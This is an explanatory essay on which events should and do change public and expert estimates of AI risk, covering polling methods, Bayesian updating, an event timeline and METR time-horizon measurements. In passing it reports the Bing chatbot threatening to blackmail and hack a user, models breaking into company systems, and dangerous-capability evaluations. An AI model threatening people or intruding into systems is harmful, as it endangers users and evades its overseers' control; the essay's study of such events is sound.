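# Which events change public and expert estimates of AI risk

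## What a risk estimate is and what should change it

AI risk usually means the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause very large-scale harm, including human extinction. People could use AI systems to make weapons or attack infrastructure, or the systems could pursue goals their makers did not intend and nobody might manage to stop them. A few researchers argued about this for years with little public notice. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the argument to a mass audience, and since then pollsters, academic survey teams and forecasting panels have repeatedly asked how dangerous AI is. During the same period, there have been stronger models, alarming test results, accidents and warnings from well-known scientists, any of which might change someone's answer.

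Only some of these events should change a person's estimate of AI risk. A chatbot's embarrassing mistake and a laboratory test in which a model breaks into a computer network may both make the news, but only the break-in bears much on the risk of catastrophe. To tell whether opinion responds to evidence or to embarrassing incidents, we need to know what a survey answer measures and how much a sensible person should have changed their estimate.

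### Concern, risk estimates and salience

A *risk estimate* is a stated probability that AI causes a specified catastrophe by a specified date. Anyone who quotes "the expert estimate" without naming the event could be off by a factor of ten or more. In May and June 2026, the median AI expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the experts' median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

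*Concern* is how worried a respondent says they are, which is not a probability. Someone who puts extinction at 1% may be more worried than someone who puts it at 20%. The worry may also be about something other than extinction, such as a job or a child's homework. *Salience* is how readily AI risk comes to mind, or how high it ranks among other issues.

People often confuse how likely they think a risk is with how high a priority they give it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), from the US online magazine The Argument, is an example. The magazine polled 3,008 registered voters, and 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and a quarter of all voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. "Don't care" goes further than the data, because a voter can worry a great deal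 about AI and still worry more about the rent. "Likely" is also not a risk estimate in the strict sense, since it has no number attached. Only about 2% of voters both called extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, so most of the 6% must have had some other worry about AI.

An issue's rank also depends on the other issues on the list, so a war can push AI down without anybody changing their mind about AI. Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the leading priorities in a Gallup poll. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI.

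Surveys can also measure salience with an open question that asks respondents to name threats to humanity without giving them a list. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, points out that this format captures whatever is already at the top of people's minds and leaves out dangers they had never considered. In one such survey, about 7% of US respondents and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. A mention doesn't show how probable a respondent thinks the threat is. As the discussion around *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* points out, people who place AI among their top three extinction risks can still hold very different views of how likely extinction is.

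### The public, AI researchers and trained forecasters

Public polls use large samples and short questions, and many respondents may be thinking seriously about AI risk for the first time. AI researchers know the technology, but building a system is a different skill from predicting how it will affect the world.

A much-quoted estimate comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A mean so far above the median suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. The question set no deadline, so the 5% is not quite a full risk estimate. One criticism in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*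 is that speculative scenarios distract from the discrimination, privacy and labour problems AI already causes. This criticism is about priorities, so someone could accept it and still think 5% is about right.

Trained forecasters are people with a record of accurate prediction, and the best known are the superforecasters. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, says they earned the name by forecasting very accurately for a year or two on short-run questions such as foreign elections and the price of gold. In a tournament the institute ran, AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. The two groups agreed almost exactly on extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so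 the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. But nobody has a track record on extinction, and Karger concedes that researchers don't yet know how to elicit very low probabilities well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced a three-year panel that repeatedly questions experts, superforecasters and the public.

### Embarrassment and evidence

A *surface embarrassment* is a visible, easily mocked AI failure that is weak evidence about AI's ability to cause large-scale harm. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in a scenario written for a survey of 960 Americans. Someone preparing a trivia night asks a chatbot which African countries start with K, and it overlooks Kenya and answers that there are none. This error is about as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in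 one that is not.

Such failures are also the ones people notice. When Li and colleagues asked what might go wrong in everyday uses, 26.7% of responses mentioned made-up answers and 27.8% mentioned unsatisfactory output, while few mentioned malicious use. Most participants used these tools, and they noticed failures that a user can see on the screen.

*Risk-relevant evidence* is a result that is more likely if catastrophic risk is high than if it is low. One example is the AI company Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, forecasters who expected governments to restrict AI releases early read that decision as a sign that models had become dangerously capable. Companies make money by releasing models, so they should hold back dangerous models more often than harmless ones. The possibility that the decision was a publicity stunt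 weakens the evidence but does not eliminate it.

Some events are easy to mock but still give some evidence about risk. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced conversations full of deception, manipulation and blackmail, which many people could easily laugh off. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2023) thought this was not the kind of deception that matters most, but was hardly good news. The chats were almost no evidence about whether an AI system could cause mass harm. They did suggest that a large company could release a system whose behaviour it had not foreseen, which is a little more likely in a world where control of AI goes badly.

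### Bayes' rule with a 5% starting point

How much is "a little"? Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for revising a probability. In odds form, which the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* sets out, it runs:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds describe someone's view before an event, and the posterior odds describe the view they should hold after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the event if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

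The researchers' median of 5% can serve as the prior. In this example, "high risk" means that the catastrophe is coming and "low risk" means that it isn't, so the probability of high risk is the risk estimate itself. A 5% chance is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. An event that is twice as likely if risk is high as if it is low doubles the odds to 2 to 19, which raises the estimate to 2/21, or about 9.5%.

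A likelihood ratio of 2 raises an estimate of 5% to just under 10%. Raising it above 50% takes a combined ratio above 19, which can come from one piece of evidence or several, because the ratios of independent observations multiply. Five independent events with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 32, which raises the estimate to about 63%. Five newspaper stories about one incident can't be combined this way because they aren't independent.

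Nobody can look these ratios up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that even where the individual likelihoods are vague, people can often put reasonable upper and lower bounds on their ratio. For AI events, such bounds are about the best anyone can hope for. One can argue that a ratio is close to 1, or clearly above 3, and that is often enough to tell whether an estimate should change a lot or a little.

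### Expected and surprising events

When a breakthrough that nearly everyone expected arrives, it should barely change a person's estimate of catastrophic risk, however impressive it is. Suppose the breakthrough was 95% likely if risk is high and 90% likely if risk is low. The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so an estimate of 5% rises to about 5.3%. Had the breakthrough failed to arrive, the ratio would have been 5/10 and the estimate would have dropped to about 2.6%. Before the event, a person with these expectations faced roughly a nine-in-ten chance of a tiny rise and a one-in-ten chance of a larger fall, and the weighted average of the two outcomes is exactly 5%.

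Someone's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gave this rule its name.

Someone who follows the field less closely might have thought the same breakthrough 40% likely if risk is high and 10% likely if it is low. Their ratio is 4, so their risk estimate should rise from 5% to about 17%. If the public's estimates jump after an event and researchers' estimates stay flat, that therefore doesn't prove either group reasoned badly.

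Becoming much more worried about AI when something fully expected happens suggests a mistake in the earlier estimate. Carlsmith described how many people who weren't worried become worried after trying a new model. In his example, which uses the then-hypothetical GPT-6, someone is 80% sure that the model will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 42%. But the danger feels faint from a distance, so they might guess 20% and 10% for the two cases, which gives 18%. When the model arrives and is as smart as they expected, their estimate rises to 50%. Most of that increase should already have been in their estimate. Carlsmith said he had made a version of this mistake himself. He had published a 5% estimate of doom by 2070 alongside a 65% chance that the relevant advanced systems would exist by then. Together those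 figures implied about 92% confidence that things would go well once such systems existed, and he did not expect to feel nearly that confident when facing one.

The direction of a change can still be predictable. A person who is 99% sure who won an election should expect to reach 100% after reading the newspaper, with a 1% chance of falling to zero instead. But under Bayes' rule, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel now collects conditional answers that make excessive increases easier to spot. The median expert put an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who holds both estimates should move to 10%, and no higher, on news of rapid progress alone.

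Reassuring results must also change a risk estimate. Suppose a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, a test of whether a model could help with serious harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, would find such an ability 60% of the time if risk is high and 30% of the time if it is low. A positive finding raises a 5% estimate to 9.5%. A clean result, which is 40% likely if risk is high and 70% likely if it is low, must lower the estimate to about 2.9%. Raising the estimate after a bad result but not lowering it after a good one repeats the logic of the witch trials, an example Yudkowsky borrowed from the priest Friedrich Spee, in which both a wicked life and a virtuous one proved guilt. The size of the drop depends on the quality of the test, and a clean result should lower the estimate very little if the testers would probably have missed the ability anyway.

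A calm reaction to a dramatic event can be reasonable. The person may have expected the event and already allowed for it. Or they may have found the thing they feared less frightening than they had imagined, which Carlsmith accepts as evidence that the earlier fear was too high. But he adds that people also get used to things quickly, and that a milestone may seem harmless merely because ordinary life continues around it. These reactions look the same from the outside, so telling them apart requires a record of what the person expected beforehand.

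### Four explanations for a shift

When answers do change, the simplest explanation is that people are responding to *evidence*. They have rough expectations about AI and revise them when something happens that doesn't fit. This explanation only requires that people can tell a surprising and serious result from a silly one, not that they calculate probabilities. If it is right, estimates should rise most after unexpected events that are informative about catastrophe, barely change after embarrassments, and fall after good news.

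Others emphasize *attention*. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs hold that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, after which opinion can move quickly. Jain compares this to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights, when polls gave little hint beforehand of how much overturning it would hurt Republicans in 2022. Even sensible people believe more things than they can keep in mind at once, and an event can remind them of an old belief. On this account, salience and concern should rise with the amount of coverage, whatever the event reveals, and fall back when the coverage stops, while stated probabilities should change much less.

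Another account is that people follow *trusted messengers*. Hardly anyone can judge a cybersecurity test of an AI model, so most people reasonably rely on someone who can. When a prominent person or institution takes a position and others use it to form their own, political scientists call the signal an *elite cue*. Carlsmith counts experts who sign letters and quit their jobs as legitimate evidence of risk, so this account overlaps with the evidence account. Their predictions differ when a famous figure issues a warning with no new result behind it. If messengers drive opinion, answers should still change, and change most among people who trust the speaker.

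Finally, the shift may be an artefact of measurement, with nobody having changed their mind. In a survey of 912 college graduates alongside the superforecaster tournament, the median chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. When the researchers showed the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. The choice of respondents also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before the Harvard event, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the researcher survey was in the 40–60% band, compared with the researchers' 5%. Self-selection probably explains part of the gap. A shift caused by measurement should appear when the wording, answer format or sample changes, and disappear when pollsters keep all three the same.

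## Choosing a survey series that can show a change

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov reported that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. A month later, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% believed AI could threaten civilization. These figures don't establish a 15-point rise in a month, because the second poll asked about a milder outcome, and about belief instead of concern.

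To find out whether an event changed people's minds, an analyst needs polls from before and after it that are otherwise as similar as possible. Most AI polls are *repeated cross-sections*, in which the pollster asks a new sample the same question each time. A few are *matched panels*, in which the pollster returns to the same people and can see who changed their answer. With either kind, the analyst should check the wording first, then the population, survey mode and interview dates, and finally whether there are enough waves (rounds of interviews) to show how much answers vary when little is happening.

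### Identical wording

Small changes in wording are easy to miss. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 43% of Americans were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Early in 2026, YouGov asked an almost identical question about "a technology" instead of AI, and 41% were concerned. A respondent in 2026 could have been thinking of nuclear weapons, so the difference may not reflect a slight decline in concern about AI, even though it would look like one on a graph.

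The answer options matter as well. YouGov offers two levels of concern, two levels of unconcern and "not sure". Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) offered three levels of concern, one level of unconcern ("not at all concerned") and an option for people unfamiliar with the topic. About a month after YouGov's 43%, Verasight reported that 69% of Americans were concerned about AI dominating humans. The scale can't explain the whole gap, because YouGov asked about extinction rather than domination. But people who were "not very concerned" had no suitable answer on Verasight's scale, and some of them presumably chose "somewhat".

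Offering a middle answer can change the result even more. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), written for the website Our World in Data, compares five US surveys. Many people chose a middle answer when pollsters offered one, including 37% in the survey by Pew Research Center (2026). Only 9% gave a positive view in that survey and in Gallup's, which also had a middle answer. The table shows the other four surveys in Roser's comparison and a Reuters/Ipsos poll. "Neither" combines middle answers, "not sure" and refusals.

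| Poll (2026) | Negative | Positive | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 39% | 18% | 43% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | 39% | 11% | 50% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 57% | 42% | 1% |

Ipsos ran both the September and the October poll. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reported for Reuters that 39% of Americans in September thought AI was having a negative impact on society. About three weeks later, 57% said AI was bad for society, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). Treating the two polls as one series would show an 18-point rise in negative views and a 31-point rise in positive ones. Opinion can't have moved that far in both directions in three weeks. Half of the September respondents were unsure or gave no answer,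 while almost everybody chose a side in October.

Roser concludes that more Americans are negative than positive about AI however pollsters ask, and all five surveys support that. But negative answers outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey and by less than one and a half to one in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll. The middle answer doesn't explain all of the difference, because the surveys also ask about different things, such as excitement or the effect on the country over ten years. The safest way to measure change is to compare a survey only with other rounds of the same survey.

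### YouGov's two polls of April 2023

Earlier questions can influence later answers. In the first of YouGov's two April 2023 polls, 20,810 adults were asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, then whether to pause some AI development, and then the extinction question. The pause question mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have alarmed people just before they said how concerned they were.

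After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov designed a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped the intelligence question and moved the pause question to after the extinction question. It first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause, and then asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes. Respondents could also say it was impossible for AI to end humanity, and 10% did. Again, 46% were very or somewhat concerned.

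This is good evidence that the first result was not just a product of the questions before it. It is weaker evidence that question order has no effect, because YouGov changed several things at once and their effects could have cancelled out. For example, moving the pause question may have lowered concern, while a list of ways for humanity to die may have raised it. With 1,000 people in the second poll, a net effect of three or four points could also have gone unnoticed.

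YouGov ran a cleaner test of the pause question by randomly assigning each respondent to one of three wordings. Support for a six-month pause was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the supporters' case and 60% with both sides' cases. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but only about 330 people saw each version, so a gap of less than about seven points could easily be chance. The first poll, which also used the supporters' wording, found 69% support. The eight-point fall from that poll to this one has no clear explanation, because the timing, the preceding questions and the population surveyed all changed between them.

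### Do people have a belief to measure?

A common objection to all of these polls is that most people have no settled belief about AI and extinction, so they make up an answer when asked, and that answer has little to do with how they vote or whom they trust.

YouGov's second poll gives this objection some support. Before mentioning any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Then 46% expressed concern about AI ending it, and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. Anyone concerned about nuclear extinction is concerned about extinction, so the general question should have produced the highest figure. It produced the lowest, so naming a cause evidently created some of the concern.

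Other evidence, however, suggests that opinions about AI are fairly stable. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers interviewed 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026 and reinterviewed 1,241 of them in June and July. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers and 0 no relationship. The correlation for how often they said they used AI was 0.66, so their opinions were about as consistent as their reports of their own behaviour. Answers about extinction may be less stable, though, because it is a more remote subject than AI's effect on the country.

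A survey series can be useful even if people largely improvise their answers from whatever is on their minds, because asking the same question in the same way will still detect a change in what is on their minds. But that would be a change in salience, and it would be wrong to describe it as a change of belief.

### Population, survey mode, dates and waves

Some polls interview all adults, while others interview only adult citizens or registered voters, and these groups' answers can differ by as much as a typical reported shift in opinion. In an August 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 33% of all adults and 37% of registered voters approved of Donald Trump's performance as president (Ipsos, 2026). Switching from one group to the other between waves would have produced a four-point change even if nobody had changed their mind.

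The way pollsters recruit people also matters. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, and Roser left such polls out of the comparison because they can be badly biased. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Such bias is a serious problem for estimating what share of the public is worried, but less serious for measuring change. Subtracting one wave from another removes a constant error, such as always overstating concern by five points, but not an error that changes because the panel attracts a different sort of person after AI becomes big news.

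Pew's best-known AI question, on whether people feel more concerned or more excited, has changed in both wording and survey mode, which is how people answer (for instance, online or by telephone). Pew ran the panel's surveys entirely online until June 2024 and now interviews some people by telephone. The 2021 version of the question began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew treats the results as one trend. The ratio of concerned to excited rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026, which is probably too much for these changes to explain. A three-point change between 2021 and the next wave would be more suspect.

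Interview dates matter more than publication dates. Pew published an analysis of AI opinion on September 16, 2026, but it had interviewed people between June 22 and 28, so nothing that happened after June 28 could have affected their answers. Long interview periods are also a problem, because an event may fall in the middle of one. Annenberg's summer wave ran from June 16 to July 19, in two batches with a gap from June 29 to July 6. An analyst could compare the batches before and after an event in that gap, but each batch would have only half the sample.

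Two waves are not enough to tell a sudden change from a gradual one. The share concerned about extinction was 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and 37% in March 2025, before YouGov found 43% in June. The two earlier readings suggest that concern was level before the rise. Ideally, a series would have several waves before an event and several after it, so that it also shows whether a rise lasted.

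It is also best to choose the series before looking at the results, because different answers in the same survey can support different conclusions. YouGov asked people in March 2025 and again in spring 2026 to pick words for their feelings about advances in AI. The share choosing "concerned" was 47% both times, while the share choosing "skeptical" fell from 44% to 38%. Depending on which word they tracked, a writer could report no change or fading doubts about AI.

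### How large a change has to be

Even two perfect polls of an unchanged public will give slightly different results, because they reach different people. The standard error of the difference measures how large such chance gaps tend to be:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares giving the answer in each wave, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. If opinion hasn't changed, the gap will be smaller than 1.96 standard errors about 95% of the time. Analysts usually call a larger gap statistically significant.

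This formula assumes simple random samples, which pollsters rarely have. They weight their data, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age and education. Weighting usually makes results less precise. The *design effect* is the factor by which it increases the variance, so an analyst multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported a design effect of 1.68 for its survey of early 2026, so its 1,330 respondents were about as informative as a simple random sample of 790.

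Design effects vary a good deal between polls. The Marist Poll (2025) reported 1.19 for an AI survey of 1,542 adults. Ipsos gives a margin of error of 2.9 points for its August 2026 poll of 1,215 people, which implies a design effect of about 1.06. YouGov's weights in March 2025 had an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.921. Adding the square of that standard deviation to 1, a standard approximation, gives a design effect of about 1.85. Applying Annenberg's 1.68 to every poll is therefore a rough correction, slightly too small for YouGov and too large for Ipsos.

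### YouGov's rise in 2025

YouGov interviewed 1,132 people in March 2025, when 37% were concerned about extinction, and 1,112 in June, when 43% were. The calculation runs:

√[(0.37 × 0.63)/1,132 + (0.43 × 0.57)/1,112] ≈ 0.0206

Before any design effect is applied, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, so the six-point rise is 2.9 standard errors. A design effect of 1.68 reduces that to 2.2 standard errors. YouGov's March weights imply a design effect of 1.85, which reduces it to 2.1 standard errors if the June weights were similar.

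The rise is therefore statistically significant, but not by much. With the largest correction, its 95% confidence interval runs from about half a point to 11.5 points. The published figures are whole numbers, so the unrounded rise could be anywhere between five and seven points, and a five-point rise would not be significant. Combining the March sample with the 1,110 respondents from the late 2024 wave gives a more precise baseline of about 36.5%. The June figure is about 2.7 standard errors above that baseline, even with the larger design effect.

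Other answers in the June poll moved the same way. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 40% in March to 47%. This adds only limited support for a real change, because the same people answered both questions, and an unusually pessimistic sample would have raised both figures. Concern probably did rise that spring, but these figures don't identify a cause.

### Reuters/Ipsos's "new high" in 2026

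The negative share on the Reuters/Ipsos question about AI's impact on society rose much less, from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, but the headline was more dramatic. The news site bdnews24 ran a Reuters story on it as *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The September poll had 1,277 respondents. The August poll had 1,215, if the 36% comes from the Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 21–24.

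These numbers give a standard error of 1.9 points, so the three-point rise is about 1.5 standard errors. Ipsos's small design effect leaves that almost unchanged, but Annenberg's, which is 1.68, reduces it to 1.2. If opinion hadn't changed, a gap of at least three points would appear about one time in eight, or nearly one in four with Annenberg's design effect.

Lange was right that 39% was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, but new highs are common in a short series. With one poll a month from March to September, the last of the seven readings would be the highest about one time in seven even if opinion never changed.

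Opinion may still have changed, but the polls were too small to tell. With Ipsos's own design effect, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven, so the true increase could have been as large as YouGov's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point rise, a pollster would need about 4,300 people in each wave with Ipsos's design effect, or about 6,900 with a design effect of 1.68.

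Interviewing the same people again is a cheaper way to gain precision, because it removes much of the chance variation between samples. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 48.9% to 60.6% in about four months. Treating the waves as separate samples gives a confidence interval of 6.9 to 16.6 points for the rise. Among people interviewed both times, the average rise was similar, at 12.5 points, with a narrower interval of 9.0 to 16.1. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell by 2.4 points, which was not significant by either method. Opposition to local data centers can therefore rise sharply without people becoming more pessimistic about AI.

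### Belief and priority

Belief in AI risk and the priority people give AI as an issue need separate survey series, because an event could raise one a great deal without changing the other. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters called AI-caused extinction likely, 6% ranked AI among their top two issues, and about 2% did both. If the two answers were unrelated, 1.6% would have done both. As far as the rounded figures can show, then, voters who thought extinction likely were hardly any more likely to rank AI as a top issue.

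Answers about likelihood and concern can also differ. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is fair if any chance counts as a risk, but the figure doesn't show how large they think the chance is.

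Some priority questions can't measure concern about AI. In its August 2026 poll, Ipsos asked for the most important problem facing the country and published 14 named categories, including corruption, morality and terrorism, but not AI. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI would probably have chosen "economy, unemployment, and jobs", and someone afraid of extinction might have ended up in "other", which held 7% of the sample. If an AI disaster made AI the country's main worry, this series would show it only as a rise in "other".

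## Listing the events and grading what they show

To explain a change between two waves of a poll, an analyst needs a list of what happened in between. It is best to write the list before looking at the polls, because an analyst who has already seen a rise in June can too easily go looking for something alarming in May.

The calendar has five classes of events: capability releases (new models or new feats by models), autonomy benchmarks (which measure how much work a model can do unaided), dangerous-capability evaluations, incidents and public warnings. Each event is dated to the day the public could first have known about it, which in 2026 was often months after it happened.

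| Became public | Class | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 30, 2022 | Capability release | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| Feb 2023 | Incident | Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatens users |
| Mar 14, 2023 | Capability release | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| Mar 22, 2023 | Public warning | Open letter calls for a six-month pause |
| May 30, 2023 | Public warning | Scientists and AI executives sign a statement on extinction |
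| Feb 2024 | Incident | Google's Gemini produces absurd historical images |
| May 2024 | Incident | Google's search summaries recommend glue on pizza |
| Jan 20, 2025 | Capability release | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| Mar 19, 2025 | Autonomy benchmark | METR introduces time horizons; the best model reaches about an hour |
| May 22, 2025 | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Anthropic adds safeguards after biological-risk tests |
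| July 8, 2025 | Incident | Grok posts antisemitic messages |
| Feb 20, 2026 | Autonomy benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 reaches about 12 hours |
| Mar 26, 2026 | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Claude Mythos leaks; Anthropic announces it on April 7 |
| July 21, 2026 | Incident | OpenAI says its models broke into Hugging Face |
| July 30–Sept 18, 2026 | Incident | Anthropic, Meta and Google disclose break-ins |
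| Early Sept 2026 | Public warning | Researchers call for AI to slow down |
| Sept 24, 2026 | Incident | Australia reveals a breach of a Medicare portal |
| Oct 6, 2026 | Capability release | OpenAI posts hundreds of mathematics results |
| Nov 20, 2026 | Autonomy benchmark | METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours |

### From ChatGPT to Grok

ChatGPT introduced most people to language models, but specialists already knew the technology. OpenAI had built the chatbot from a model that finished training in early 2022. Its popularity surprised specialists more than its abilities did.

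Microsoft's Bing chatbot began making its threats a few months later. An essay in Fortune (2026) quotes its message to the philosopher Seth Lazar: "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". According to the essay, few people worried because Bing couldn't do any of this, but an AI *agent*, which can act on a computer as well as reply, now can. The same threat would therefore be stronger evidence of danger in 2026 than in 2023.

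GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam. Outside testers also found it ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own, but this reassuring result drew much less notice. Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neither document contained a new test result, so both are useful for studying whether people follow trusted messengers.

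Google's mistakes in 2024 were closer to pure embarrassment. Its Gemini model generated images of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers, and its search summaries suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler. This was much more offensive, but it didn't reveal any new ability.

Two events from 2025 are more relevant to catastrophic risk. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model and whose weights anyone could download. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day. The fall in Nvidia's share price is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, but the release matters because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than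 it had used on any earlier model, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Anthropic described the safeguards as a precaution and had not established that the model could provide such help.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress with a *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve, which one can write as:

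P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. If β were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, so a 50% horizon of four hours would go with an 80% horizon of one hour. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works alone, and models usually finish several times faster than people do.

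*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The table uses revised estimates from METR (2026), except for the Opus 4.6 figure, which comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
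| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It built a harder set, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months implies a doubling about every 4.2 months, but this is only a rough check because the two measurements used different tasks.

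The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Long tasks are a particular problem because when METR revised its estimates in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

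The same multiple of task length can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the apparent progress between GPT-4 and early 2025 falls in the range from 2 to 30 minutes.

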